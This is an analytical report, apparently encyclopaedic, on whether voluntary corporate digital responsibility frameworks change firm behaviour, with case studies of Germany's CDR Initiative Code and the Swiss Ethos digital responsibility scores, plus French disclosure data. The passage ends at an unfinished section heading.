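# Did voluntary corporate digital responsibility frameworks change what firms do?

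## What these frameworks are and how to tell changed behaviour from signalling

Corporate digital responsibility (CDR) is a firm's responsibility for the effects of its data and digital technology, beyond what the law requires. It covers, for example, how long a company keeps its customers' records, whether its hiring software treats applicants fairly and how much electricity its data centres use. Companies usually take on this responsibility through a voluntary framework, a set of commitments that no law obliges them to adopt. The firm, its industry or a government may write the commitments. It is hard to establish whether signing a framework changes what a firm does, because the firms that sign are often unlike those that don't, and outsiders mostly see documents rather than conduct.

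### From social to digital responsibility

Corporate digital responsibility (CDR) grew out of corporate social responsibility, the older view that a company owes something to society as well as to its owners. In 1991 the management scholar Archie Carroll drew a firm's duties as a pyramid, with making a profit at the base, then obeying the law, then acting ethically, and being a good corporate citizen at the top. In *Gemeinsamkeiten bei Corporate Digital Responsibility schaffen*, a German paper on common ground in the field, Carl, Blachetta and colleagues (2025) trace the digital version to about 2015, when the consultancy Accenture promoted it. Companies took up the term first. Germany's justice ministry founded a CDR Initiative in 2018, and academics followed in large numbers only from 2021.

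People still disagree about what corporate digital responsibility (CDR) covers. Herden, Alliu and colleagues (2021), in *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, extend all four levels of Carroll's pyramid to digital matters, so that obeying the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, counts as part of CDR. Plateforme RSE, France's advisory platform on corporate responsibility, also includes GDPR compliance in its *Corporate Digital Responsibility* (2021), alongside the ethics of AI software and the social and environmental effects of digital business. Lobschat, Mueller and colleagues, in *Corporate digital responsibility*, define CDR as a set of shared values and norms. Carl and colleagues held a workshop in which 15 experts agreed, after ten rounds of redrafting, to define it as "holistic responsible corporate action" with regard to the impact of digital technologies and data.

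The choice of definition affects how CDR is measured. If CDR consists of values, a company can satisfy the definition by writing its values down. If it includes obeying the law, a company gets credit for conduct that was already required. Limiting the term to conduct beyond the law avoids the second problem, but the boundary moves as new laws are passed. Since 2015 the European Union has passed the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, which make some previously voluntary conduct compulsory as they take effect.

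The frameworks come in six main kinds:

- A code is a list of commitments that several firms sign, like the one Germany's CDR Initiative published in 2021.
- A score is a rating that an outside body gives a firm, often from the firm's own public documents.
- A label is a mark that a firm may display on a product or service once it meets a list of criteria.
- A pledge is a short public promise, often one that rivals make together.
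- A report is a regular account of the firm's own performance. ESG reporting, which covers environmental, social and governance matters, is the most developed type, and some of it is now compulsory.
- A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

### Statement, disclosure and conduct

A company that promises to delete location data after 30 days has made a statement. If it publishes a yearly count of the records it deleted, it has made a disclosure. What it actually does with the data after 30 days is its conduct.

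Evidence about what firms report is often treated as evidence about what they do. The German Institute for Ecological Economy Research studied how more than 60 large German companies deal with corporate digital responsibility in their sustainability reports, which is good evidence about what companies choose to write. A firm with a long chapter on data ethics may handle data more carefully than its rivals, or it may have more communications staff.

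The line between changed behaviour and signalling is sometimes unclear. When a firm has promised to publish something, publishing it is conduct. Many frameworks also require procedures instead of results. Potoski and Prakash's (2013) review of voluntary environmental programmes, *Green Clubs*, lists pollution targets, disclosure rules, product features and management practices among the things a programme may require. A firm can appoint a data ethics officer as promised and still collect the same data in the same way. Assessing conduct therefore means finding out both whether the firm kept its promise and whether keeping it made any difference to customers or the public.

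### When a pledge carries information

A firm signals when it takes a visible step to show others what kind of firm it is. The step is informative only if it would be harder or more expensive for a worse firm to take.

Suppose an industry has 100 firms. Fifty are careful with customers' data, fifty are careless, and customers cannot tell which is which. A reputation for care is worth €5 million in extra business. The industry association launches a pledge to "handle data responsibly". Signing costs each firm €1 million in staff time and publicity, and nobody checks what firms do afterwards. If customers believe the pledge, careful and careless firms both gain €4 million by signing. All 100 sign, so customers still know only that a signatory has a 50% chance of being careful. Raising the cost for every firm doesn't help, because all of them would still sign at €4 million and none would at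 €6 million.

Next, add a third-party audit, a check by an outside body with access to non-public evidence. The careful firms already do most of what the pledge demands, so passing costs them €2 million each. The careless ones would have to rebuild their systems, at €8 million. With €5 million at stake, careful firms join and clear €3 million, while careless firms stay out because joining would lose them €3 million. The signature now identifies a careful firm. The general condition is

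cost to a good firm < reward < cost to a bad firm.

The economist Michael Spence developed this logic in 1973 to explain how job applicants use education to show employers their ability. Potoski and Prakash apply it to voluntary programmes.

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can verify. Cheap talk can still inform when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a driver who indicates left has no reason to lie. A careless firm and its customers want different things, so its pledge may not inform them. Firms may still keep signing uninformative pledges because, as Potoski and Prakash point out, investors or customers may punish firms for staying out of a programme without rewarding those that join.

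Even a perfectly informative signal need not change anyone's behaviour. In the version with the audit, the fifty careful firms joined and carried on as before. If the reward rises to €10 million, a careless firm profits by spending €8 million on reform, so all 100 firms join. The badge then no longer distinguishes one firm from another, but half the industry has reformed. This result depends on the audit, because without it a careless firm would sign for €1 million, change nothing and keep the rest of the reward.

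### Members who were better all along

If firms that already behave well are more likely to join a framework, members will look better than non-members even if the framework changes nothing. This pre-existing difference is the selection effect. The treatment effect is the change in conduct that the framework caused. Measuring it requires estimating the counterfactual, or what members would have done without the framework.

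For example, a researcher could count complaints about data misuse per 100,000 customers in the year before a hypothetical data protection code and again two years later.

| | Before the code | After the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Non-members | 40 | 35 | −5 |

The association that runs the code can truthfully say that members draw fewer than half as many complaints as non-members, and that members' complaints have fallen by a quarter since they signed. Both could be true even if joining changed nothing. Suppose a payments supplier used by every firm fixed a fault that had been generating five complaints per 100,000 customers, and members' complaints fell from 20 to 15 per 100,000 as a result. Non-members' complaints would have fallen by the same five, and members would already have had fewer complaints than non-members before they signed.

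The method that exposes this is difference-in-differences. It takes the change among members and subtracts the change among a control group of non-members over the same period:

(15 − 20) − (35 − 40) = 0.

If members' complaints had dropped to 9, the result would have been (9 − 20) − (35 − 40) = −6, a reduction of six complaints that could plausibly be due to the code. Comparing members with non-members only afterwards mixes the code's effect with existing differences between the two groups, while comparing members before and after mixes it with whatever else happened in those years. Subtracting the non-members' change from the members' change removes both the starting gap and the shared trend.

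It removes them only if, without the code, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The supplier's fix guaranteed that here. Real data come with no such guarantee, and the result can depend on whether the analyst compares absolute or percentage changes. Members' complaints fell by 25% and non-members' by 12.5%, so an analyst who worked in percentages and didn't know about the fix would have credited the code. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups were already moving together over several years before the start date.

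Comparing members with non-members can overstate a programme's effect. A company may join after a scandal, in its worst year, and then recover as it would have done anyway. A new chief executive may sign the code and also clean up the firm. Potoski and Prakash name this problem of an unobserved cause of both joining and improving as a main reason the counterfactual is so hard to establish outside an experiment. The comparison can also understate the effect, because some non-members copy a programme's practices without paying for certification. When a whole industry signs on the same day, there is no control group.

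### Four accounts of why firms join

Potoski and Prakash start from an information problem. Some firms would spend money on better conduct if customers, investors or regulators rewarded them for it. Some of those people would do so, but they can't tell which firms behave well. A voluntary programme gives its members a shared brand. Only members can use the brand, and one member's use doesn't leave less for the others, so economists call it a club good. In return, members mainly have to meet the programme's standards. Some will try to get the reputation without doing the work, so the programme needs external audits, public disclosure and sanctions, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords". Strict standards make the brand more valuable but put firms off joining. Nash found that among government-run programmes, those offering the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members.

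The club account would be supported if members improved more than they would have without joining, especially where enforcement is strong and someone rewards membership. There is some evidence of this. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their compliance with government regulations. Their later review also reports failures, including the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and notes that few studies compare one programme with another. The claim that stronger enforcement leads to more improvement is therefore less well tested than the claim that some programmes work.

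The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many policies and departments because others expect a proper organisation to have them. Adopting them earns legitimacy, which brings money and support. These policies often fit daily work badly, so organisations adopt them on paper while daily practice stays the same, which is called decoupling. They avoid close inspection, and managers trust that people are doing their jobs. A company can sincerely adopt an AI ethics charter and still never consider it when deciding which products to launch. Evidence of decoupling would be a wave of firms adopting near-identical policies, with no budget or authority behind them and no change in outcomes.

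Other sociologists are more hopeful about the same social pressure. They think firms in a network such as the United Nations Global Compact teach one another what decent practice looks like. Their view would be supported if members gradually improved without audits or sanctions.

A third group of scholars thinks the state matters most. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, study self-regulation by industry in European environmental policy and ask whether it needs a "shadow of hierarchy", the prospect that government will step in if industry fails. If firms act under threat of law, they should make commitments soon after a credible threat, and their conduct should improve while the threat lasts and slip when it fades. But Niclas Meyer found a case where a credible threat was not enough. In intermodal transport, where goods travel by a combination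 of road, rail and water, the industry found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, but the threat did not produce the self-regulation that the theory predicts. In co-regulation, industry writes or signs a code and a public authority supervises it under a law, so standing supervision replaces the threat.

Firms may also act to prevent a law from being passed. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as entry deterrence, with firms trying to keep consumers from entering politics. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers, and organising to get it would cost them 4. If firms voluntarily deliver improvements worth a little over 6, the law would add less than 4, so campaigning for it is no longer worth it. Consumers end up about as well off as if they had campaigned and won (10 − 4 = 6), and firms avoid the strict law.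 Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut toxic releases when the threat of regulation rose, measuring that threat by growth in the membership of conservation groups.

A voluntary programme that heads off stricter rules is a fair bargain only if the public judges the firms' effort correctly. A programme that does little but appears to do a lot works just as well for the firms as one that does a lot. Experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, suggest that even relatively modest voluntary programmes can dissuade voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

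Potoski and Prakash reply that campaign groups, which have no wish to shield firms from the law, also set up voluntary programmes, in forestry and fishing for example. They would judge a programme by its effects rather than its founders' motives, since one that began as a way to avoid regulation can become serious. That is reasonable, but the effects should include any law the programme prevented. Comparing members with non-members cannot reveal that loss, because the law would have applied to both.

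A fall in pollution as the threat of regulation rises fits both of the last two accounts. Telling them apart requires evidence on how the demand for legislation changed after the firms acted.

### Five questions for every framework

1. How specific is the promise? A company can break a promise to delete location data after 30 days. It can hardly break a promise to respect privacy. It also matters who may rewrite the text, since a sponsor can earn a reputation with strict rules and then quietly loosen them.

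2. Who checks it? The candidates are the firm itself, an auditor the firm pays, a public authority, or nobody. A checker who sees only published documents can verify disclosure and little else.

3. What happens on a breach? Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, treat joining a programme and obeying its rules as separate decisions, and expect the second to turn on monitoring and enforcement. A member that faces no penalty can stop after the first.

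4. What is the counterfactual? The firm may have behaved this way already, or an existing law may have required it. A stricter law might have arrived if the framework had not.

5. What did anyone measure? A count of signatories shows how many firms made a statement, and a review of their reports shows what they disclosed. For conduct, somebody has to have looked at the deleted records, the complaints or the emissions, before and after, at firms that joined and at firms that did not.

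## Germany's Corporate Digital Responsibility Initiative and its Code

Germany's justice ministry launched the CDR Initiative in May 2018 so that companies and officials could work out together what responsible digital business looks like. The first six companies to take part were Deutsche Telekom, the appliance maker Miele, the retail group Otto, the software company SAP, the mobile operator Telefónica Deutschland and the newspaper *Die Zeit*, according to the ministry's press release *Digitalisierung verantwortungsvoll gestalten* (BMJV, 2018). The members discussed realistic case studies and later had a Code to sign. The German science news service idw (2021) reported that the ministry announced the Code on 28 June 2021.

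*Farce, Frankenstein, or Future Model* (Boin, 2022), a master's thesis on the initiative, lists five first signatories: Deutsche Telekom, Otto, Telefónica, the bank ING-DiBa and the online fashion retailer Zalando. The cosmetics maker Weleda and the health insurer BARMER joined at the end of 2021, bringing the total to seven. Miele, SAP and *Die Zeit*, half of the founding group, did not sign, and none of them is among the companies known to have joined since. This is weak evidence that the Code was demanding, because firms drop out of working groups for many reasons.

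Four more companies joined the CDR Initiative in May 2024: the banking IT supplier Atruvia, the digital post company bitkasten, the construction company Markgraf and New Work, which runs the career network Xing. That makes eleven known members if nobody has left, which is few given that the ministry wants to make digital responsibility normal for companies in every sector.

### What a signatory promises

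The CDR Initiative's *Code of Corporate Digital Responsibility* (2021) consists of nine principles and 15 goals. The principles are broad; one is to put people at the centre of technology. Seven of the goals concern data, including countering bias in data analysis, profiling customers fairly and improving cyber security. The other eight are divided into two each on education, climate and resource protection, employee involvement, and inclusion.

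None of the code's goals has a numerical target or a deadline. Signatories promise to encourage responsible technology design "as far as possible" and to use digital technology to protect the environment "wherever this is feasible". A company could hardly break promises worded this way, and outsiders could not prove that it had.

The promise to report is more concrete. Signatories of the 2021 Code undertook to report every year. Under the rules in the CDR Initiative's *CDR Code and Reports*, a company must list at least one measure for each goal or justify leaving the goal out. One measure can count towards several goals. The companies are "solely responsible" for what they write. Neither the Code nor the published reporting rules provide for outside checks or penalties. Nobody grades the reports, whereas in Switzerland outsiders score large companies on their digital responsibility.

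### Boin's evaluation

In her June 2022 thesis at the Central European University in Vienna, Boin started from the business scholars Michael Porter and Mark Kramer's argument that companies do most good when they choose the social problems closest to their own business. If that is right, a Code that obliges every member to work on 15 goals should spread their efforts thin. Boin asked whether the German mixture of voluntary joining and compulsory goals avoided this.

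She interviewed five employees of member companies and two academics. She judged the benefit to society by whether membership had increased the companies' digital responsibility.

Three of the five companies said the initiative had not changed what they do. ING-DiBa's consumer protection officer denied that the bank had joined and "then suddenly discovered this topic", since regulation already required much of it. Telefónica's manager said nothing had changed because the company already had measures in place or on its agenda when the initiative began. Weleda's manager also said no, because strong measures came first. The Deutsche Telekom employee replied only that the company had been dealing with digitalisation for many years. Only BARMER's digital coordinator said yes, and she credited the exchange with other members.

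The three noes need some care, because "We were doing this already" is a flattering answer that a company might give whether or not it was true. But other evidence supports them. Saskia Dörr, a CDR researcher with no tie to the ministry or the members, told Boin that an increase could not be assumed at this stage, because the companies were committed before they joined. Alexander Brink, an academic who advises the initiative, called the members pioneers. Telefónica's manager said the ministry had invited the company as a founding member because it already saw the company as advanced, which is a clear selection effect produced by the organiser itself. Even BARMER said on its member page, the CDR Initiative's *BARMER*, that it joined to "expand our previous efforts".

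Boin nevertheless concluded that the scheme had at least the potential to be a "future model". Joining is voluntary, so only companies whose strategy suits the goals take them on, and the goals are all digital, so their efforts stay focused. Members cannot improve one area and neglect the others. Association with the ministry brings publicity and credibility, which matter to firms that need customers to trust their digital services. Telefónica's manager thought the benefits outweighed the extra work. Boin also counted greater awareness and the exchange of ideas as an increase in responsibility, and judged that the scheme almost certainly had some effect overall.

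That conclusion is much stronger on why companies like the scheme than on what it changed. The managers at ING-DiBa and Telefónica said they had picked up ideas from other members, for example on training employees, but neither named a measure their company had adopted as a result. Members would get the publicity whether or not they changed anything. Boin relies most on the point that only companies with a suitable strategy join, but this also explains why three of the five had nothing to change.

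She finished a few weeks before the first members' reports came out, so she could judge the reporting duty only by its design. She acknowledged that two of the seven members gave no interview, no consumer organisation took part, and most interviewees worked for a member or advised the scheme. The answers from Weleda and Deutsche Telekom were short emails. She recommended a later study of whether reporting works as a way to enforce the Code. No such study appears to exist, and neither does a comparison of members' conduct with that of similar firms outside the initiative, so the next best evidence is what the companies wrote.

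### What the companies reported

The table sorts some of the measures reported by three members by whether the company was already taking them, whether the law requires them at least in part, and whether they are new. Otto's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2022) is a founding member's first report. BARMER's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2023) comes from the one company that told Boin that membership had made a difference. Deutsche Telekom's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2022) and *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2023) allow a comparison of two consecutive years.

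| | Otto | BARMER | Deutsche Telekom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already running | Culture-change programme (2015), women's network (2016), digital delivery routes (2018) | Security standard for health insurers, through three official reviews by 2023 | One-page privacy notice, from an earlier summit initiative |
| Wholly or partly required by law | Limits on analysing sensitive data such as health | Electronic patient record, restricted staff access to data, notification of serious breaches | Privacy by design, rules against discrimination |
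| New | Ethical AI Community (2021) | Ethics check for digital projects (planned) | Digital ethics team (2022) |

Otto listed 33 entries and marked every one as implemented. Some measures appear under several goals, so the list contains 28 distinct measures. The Ethical AI Community, in which data specialists meet every three months, appears under three goals. Otto gave a start date for ten of the 28 measures, and at least nine of those began before the ministry published the Code. One of them, shipping bags made from plastic waste, has little to do with digital responsibility.

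The best-measured item in Otto's report is route planning at its delivery company, Hermes, which Otto said cut the distance per tour by about 7%. For an illustrative fleet of 10,000 vans driving 80 km a day, that would save 56,000 km and at least 13 tonnes of CO2 daily. The environmental gain is real, but Hermes introduced the system three years before the Code, and a delivery company has a commercial reason to drive less.

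In BARMER's report, legal duties can be hard to separate from voluntary effort. German health insurers must offer an electronic patient record, and BARMER added medication reminders and, on request, a treatment history. Insurers must also give patients a statement of their treatment costs on request. BARMER found that people struggled to understand it, so it built an overview with charts and filters into its app. The reporting rules allow credit for implementing a law in a particularly consumer-friendly way, and these additions deserve it. Other entries describe little more than compliance, such as exchanging data with outside agencies in line with the GDPR. BARMER's supplier code also requires suppliers to obey data protection law, but only expresses a wish that they observe BARMER's ethical values.

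BARMER's most promising new measure is its plan to check every digital project against the company's ethical values before launch. It first tried a systematic assessment like this when deciding whether to join TikTok. These checks would change conduct if they sometimes stopped or altered a project, but BARMER gave no example of a check that had done so.

Deutsche Telekom disclosed that it prepared its report by analysing documents, questionnaires and interviews to identify existing activities that contribute to digital responsibility. This inventory can be useful, but it is not evidence that the Code caused any of those activities. The chief executive's introduction was identical a year later. The digital ethics team was new, but the company explained that the team's work also anticipated the coming EU regulation of AI, so the law may have been the real cause.

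Deutsche Telekom also made one claim in 2022 that had been checked externally, through an audit it commissioned of its customer-service chatbots against criteria from Germany's federal cyber security office. Its 2023 entry for the same measure described staff training and internal quality control instead. The audit may well have continued, but the company had little reason to keep mentioning it because the reporting rules treat audited and unaudited claims the same.

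Companies outside the initiative publish similar material. To see whether members disclose more than other firms, the natural comparison is with the 62 large German companies whose sustainability reports the Institute for Ecological Economy Research studied. Telefónica's manager told Boin that the company could draw on its existing responsibility reports for the new one, which suggests that some of the members' disclosure would have appeared without the Code.

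### From yearly reports to one report

Members of the CDR Initiative no longer have to report every year. Kastrop (2021), a state secretary at the ministry, wrote that all members would report annually from 2022. The first reports came out on 5 July 2022, with a foreword promising new ones every year. On 6 July 2023 the CDR Initiative (2023) announced updated reports and repeated that members report annually. Members must now publish a report "at least once" and then update it "as required". This rule already appears in an earlier copy of the initiative's reporting page with a 2025 copyright line, so the change came after July 2023 and no later than 2025.

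The initiative does not explain the change on that page, but recruitment is a plausible motive. Brink told Boin in 2022 that the Code might need relaxing a little to win more companies, and BARMER's coordinator described gathering and coordinating the information as real work. The CDR Initiative's *Retrospective on the sixth CDR conference* (2025) reports one workshop's conclusion that digital responsibility must be "low-threshold", or companies will stay away. Potoski and Prakash describe this trade-off between strict rules and a large membership.

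The principles have become firmer. In 2021 signatories promised that a system's benefits to consumers would be "proportionate to the risks". In the English text of the CDR Initiative's *Our objectives*, the benefits "must far outweigh the risks". Some of the difference may come from translation. But a company risks little by accepting a stronger principle that nobody checks, and the yearly report was the only duty that an outsider could see a member neglect.

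The new rule can reasonably be defended, because yearly reports repeated a lot, as Deutsche Telekom's did, and members now publish individual measures in between. In December 2025, for example, the CDR Initiative presented Otto's in-house AI assistant and the training that goes with it. But outsiders lose a regular comparison. When a company reported on the same 15 goals every July, a reader could see whether BARMER's planned ethics check had been implemented. A company that chooses when to update can wait until it has good news. New members can also take their time over a first report. Markgraf joined in May 2024 and published its first on 29 September 2025, according to the CDR Initiative's *First CDR-Report published by our member MARKGRAF* (2025).

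### Learning from other members

The best argument for the initiative is that companies learn from one another. Four of Boin's five company interviewees valued the exchange, including two of the three who said membership had changed nothing. One practice seems to have spread. In 2022 Otto reported a two-week "digital spring clean", in which staff at 12 group companies deleted old emails and files. In September 2023 the initiative ran a joint clean-up for companies and other organisations, and BARMER's report that summer mentioned a data clean-up planned for the autumn. If Otto's campaign was the model, the initiative had a small effect, though it is hard to say how small because Otto gave no figure for the data its staff deleted.

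Firms that never join may also benefit. Brink pointed out that a family business with 1,000 employees can't afford a specialist in digital responsibility but can read the Code and borrow from it. Nobody seems to have counted how many firms have done this.

Boin expected later members to gain more than the first ones, who had put much of their existing practice into the Code. The initiative has since created a route for companies that are further behind. The CDR Initiative's *Taking on responsibility together* describes a development partnership in which its office helps an organisation to improve step by step, and states that "perfection is not a prerequisite". A free 10-to-15-minute online check gives a first assessment, and a maturity model then guides the work. A separate thematic partnership brings in organisations with expertise in one area, such as the consumer protection foundation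 Deutsche Stiftung Verbraucherschutz.

The initiative is most likely to change conduct through its development partnership, because beginners have more to change than pioneers. Not all the partners are beginners, though; Tuta, one of the newest, sells encrypted email. The partnership could also produce better evidence if the office scored each partner on the maturity model at the start and again two years later, and published both scores. So far the public evidence is a favourable account, given at the 2025 conference, of the work with the health insurer AOK PLUS.

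It is uncertain whether customers reward any of this. In the initiative's 2025 survey, 34% of respondents said they had avoided a digital product or service because of how the company behaved. The services they said they had given up included Facebook, TikTok and X, so the survey is better evidence that people avoid notorious companies than that they seek out signatories. According to the CDR Initiative, respondents also thought that companies should use independent audits to make their digital responsibility credible, but the Code doesn't call for them.

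### A possible German standard

A formal standard could give auditors criteria to audit companies against. Germany's standards body, DIN, held a first workshop on standardising corporate digital responsibility (CDR) in October 2024 and a second on 21 February 2025. The invitation to the second, *Follow-Up Workshop Normung von Corporate Digital Responsibility* (2025), includes a draft outline that covers a definition of CDR, guidance for companies, ways of measuring and showing CDR, governance structures, and reporting, with a possible link to the EU's sustainability reporting rules.

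At that point DIN was still discussing a "possible" standard. Whether it writes requirements or advice will matter, because auditors can certify companies only against requirements. The outline is closer to advice, since its sections on putting CDR into practice and on measuring it are both meant to provide "guidelines".

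## Scores and trust labels for digital responsibility

Firms can be scored without signing anything. The Ethos Foundation, which brings together more than 250 Swiss pension funds and other institutions, graded the largest companies on the Swiss stock exchange in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Ethos also advises shareholders on how to vote, which gives boards a reason to pay attention to it. In December 2020 it sent the chairs of these companies a list of seven expectations, including a code of digital responsibility, ethical principles for the use of AI and the highest standards of data protection.

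### How Ethos scored the companies

Ethos worked with EthicsGrade, a British company that rates firms on how they manage digital issues. According to Ethos' *Corporate Digital Responsibility of SMI Expanded Index Companies* (2023), companies had three months to fill in a questionnaire, while EthicsGrade's analysts answered the same questions using only websites, annual reports, codes of conduct and other public documents. They then compared the two sets of answers and recorded each one as "no", "yes", "yes and the information is public" or "other". Of the 122 questions, 98 counted towards the total score, which ran from 0 to 100, and each of these was worth between 0.4 and 1.5 points.

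A company could earn points for a policy it had never published, but Ethos also calculated a score from public information alone. The table draws on all three editions. The first, *Corporate digital responsibility of SMI Expanded Index companies* (Ethos, 2022), covers 2021, and Ethos (2023) announced the 2022 results in February 2023.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 48 | 48 | 50 |
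| Companies that answered the questionnaire | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Average score, all information | 10.5 | 22.8 | 27.5 |
| Average score, public information only | 8.5 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| Companies reporting a cybersecurity strategy | 16 | 34 | 42 |
| Companies reporting ethical principles for AI | 3 | 8 | 8 |

### Where the extra points came from

The overall average rose by 17 points in two years, while the average on public information rose by 7.1. The other 9.9 points, nearly 60% of the rise, came from answers that companies gave Ethos privately.

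Ethos published each company's 2023 score, the change in that score since 2021 and the years in which the company had answered the questionnaire. Apart from four companies new to the sample, the companies can therefore be divided into those that had answered at least once and those that never had.

| | Average 2021 | Average 2023 | Public information only, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 companies that answered at least once | 13.5 | 42.8 | 18.1 |
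| 22 companies that never answered | 7.6 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

The companies that answered gained about 29 points, and the others gained about six. Some of that gap may be a selection effect, since companies with good practices have more to report and more reason to answer. But in public documents, the companies that answered led by only about four points in 2023. The rest of their lead depends on policies that may well exist but that outsiders could not inspect.

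Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, scored 21 in 2021, when it didn't answer Ethos's questions, and 87 a year later, when it did. A company of that size is unlikely to have built most of the practices behind the higher score within a year. It probably already had many of them and told Ethos about them for the first time. In 2023 Swisscom came first again with 91.3 points, or 40 counting only public information. Its *Highlights 2024* lists the first place and the score of about 91 among the company's independent ratings and awards. Swisscom had every right to advertise the result, but a reader would not learn from it that more than half of the points rested on unpublished answers.

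In 2023 Ethos also sent out forms with the previous years' answers already filled in, so that companies only had to confirm or update them. This saved work but made it easy to keep an old "yes". Old answers apparently counted even when a company did not reply. Straumann, which makes dental implants, last answered in 2021. Its 2023 score was 30.6, compared with 13.5 on public information alone, so about 17 points must have come from its 2021 answers. Those answers would have earned points even if the policies they described had since lapsed.

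However, four companies with low scores joined the study in 2023 and lowered that year's average by more than a point. Credit Suisse and the drug company Vifor dropped out. Ethos cautioned that its study was not a field survey and that a transparent company does not necessarily behave better than others.

### Cybersecurity strategies and AI principles

EthicsGrade found that 14 companies had published information about a cybersecurity strategy in 2021, and 39 had in 2023. The number with a published procedure for data leaks rose from seven to 20.

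Eight companies reported having ethical principles for AI in 2022 and eight in 2023, but only five had made them public by 2023. One company may have newly adopted principles in 2023. Credit Suisse was among the three companies that had them in 2021, and if it was still among the eight in 2022, another company must have replaced it in 2023. By 2023, 40 of the 50 companies were using AI in some way, but only four told the public when they used it in a decision, product or service, the same number as in 2021.

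Ethos had asked these companies for both kinds of policy in the same letter and over the same three years, so its pressure alone cannot explain why one spread and the other stalled. The law and the companies' own interests are more plausible explanations. A cyberattack can shut a company down, while unfair hiring software mostly harms other people. A new Swiss data protection law also took effect on 1 September 2023, a month before the questionnaire closed. It requires companies to look for weaknesses, put security measures in place, make sure suppliers do the same and report certain incidents to the federal data protection commissioner. In their 2023 answers, 16 companies said they had revised or were revising their data protection procedures for the new law.

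In an interview on the Swiss government's website for small businesses (*Digital responsibility safeguards SMEs from reputational risks*, kmu.admin.ch), Ethos director Vincent Kaufmann attributed the improvement in cybersecurity and transparency to growing awareness of cyber threats. He added that new rules such as the data protection law had forced companies to act.

The case that investor pressure mattered is strongest where no law applied. In 2021 only the insurer Baloise had a code of digital responsibility, which it had not published. Two years later eleven companies reported having one, and Baloise and the industrial company Georg Fischer had published theirs. Both had answered the questionnaire every year, and Ethos had asked most insistently for a published code. They plausibly published because of Ethos, though Baloise only disclosed a code it already had.

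Even this cannot be tested properly, because Ethos wrote to every company in the index, leaving no control group. A better design would have been to send the letter to half the companies in the first year and the rest in the second.

### What happened after the questionnaire

Ethos dropped the questionnaire in 2024 and now collects the data itself from public documents. In its summary of that year's work, it attributed the change to the wide gap between public and private information. The change was sensible because a company can no longer raise its grade by filling in a form, but results from the two methods aren't directly comparable. Using the new method, Ethos counted 44 companies with a cybersecurity strategy in 2023, while the original study had found public evidence of 39.

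Between 2023 and 2024, the number of companies with a cybersecurity strategy rose only from 44 to 46, and the number with published AI principles from five to seven. One recent addition is Adecco, the recruitment group, which published a responsible AI policy in 2024 with principles close to those Ethos had asked for. Ethos had been talking to the company, though mainly about executive pay. The European Union's AI Act, which passed that year, treats hiring software as high-risk, so recruiters also had a legal reason to write such a policy.

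By the end of 2025, 90% of the 47 companies Ethos followed had a cybersecurity strategy and 16% had AI principles, according to its *Engagement Services Zusammenfassung der Aktivitäten 2025* (2026). After five years of letters and meetings, only 6%, or about three companies, had published principles of digital responsibility, the document Ethos wanted most. Ethos called this clearly insufficient but did not explain the drop from seven companies a year earlier. Companies may have withdrawn their principles, left the index or been assessed more strictly.

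### The same pattern in French reports

French companies offer a rough comparison, since they were under the EU's data protection law throughout and were not on Ethos' list. *The Digital Reputation Gap* (2026) tracks what 74 French listed companies disclosed about digital responsibility from 2021 to 2023. *Sample Firms and Industry Classification* names the companies, which include Air France-KLM and Vivendi but no banks or insurers. Insurers were the best-scoring sector in Ethos' study.

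The researcher checked each company's main annual filing against a list of 47 items and marked each item as present or absent. *Corporate Digital Responsibility Disclosure Index and Coding Protocol* sets a fairly demanding threshold, giving no credit for a statement that the company complies with the GDPR unless the company describes the process or control behind it. The checklist still doesn't measure how well the disclosed practices work.

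Before counting anything, the researcher divided the topics into two groups. Routine topics, such as privacy, security, digital inclusion and governance, fit familiar policies and risk reports. Accountability-sensitive topics, such as biased algorithms, surveillance, the energy use of data centres and responsibility for harm caused by automated systems, are harder to verify and more likely to expose a problem. Scores run from 0 if a company discloses none of the items to 1 if it discloses them all.

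| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine topics | 0.455 | 0.476 | 0.505 |
| Accountability-sensitive topics | 0.258 | 0.271 | 0.298 |
| Gap | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| Digital ethics, one of the sensitive topics | 0.097 | 0.120 | 0.161 |

Disclosure grew in both groups, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Disclosure on the sensitive topics grew slightly faster in percentage terms, by about 16% compared with 11%, but from a low base. The average company went from disclosing about one of the ten digital ethics items to disclosing between one and two.

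Companies whose boards had a digital committee disclosed more on both kinds of topic, even after the researcher adjusted for size, industry and other differences. The committees may have pushed for disclosure, or companies that cared about the subject may have both set up committees and written longer reports. Neither committees nor digital expertise on the board was reliably linked to a smaller gap.

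Large companies in both countries wrote readily about security and governance and much less about how their algorithms might treat people unfairly, so the Swiss results look less specific to Switzerland. The Swiss average on public information grew faster, though, from 8.5 to 15.6. Ethos may have contributed to this, but Swiss companies were also catching up with a Swiss data protection law, and the two checklists differ too much to show whether Ethos made a difference.

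### Looking for "machinewashing"

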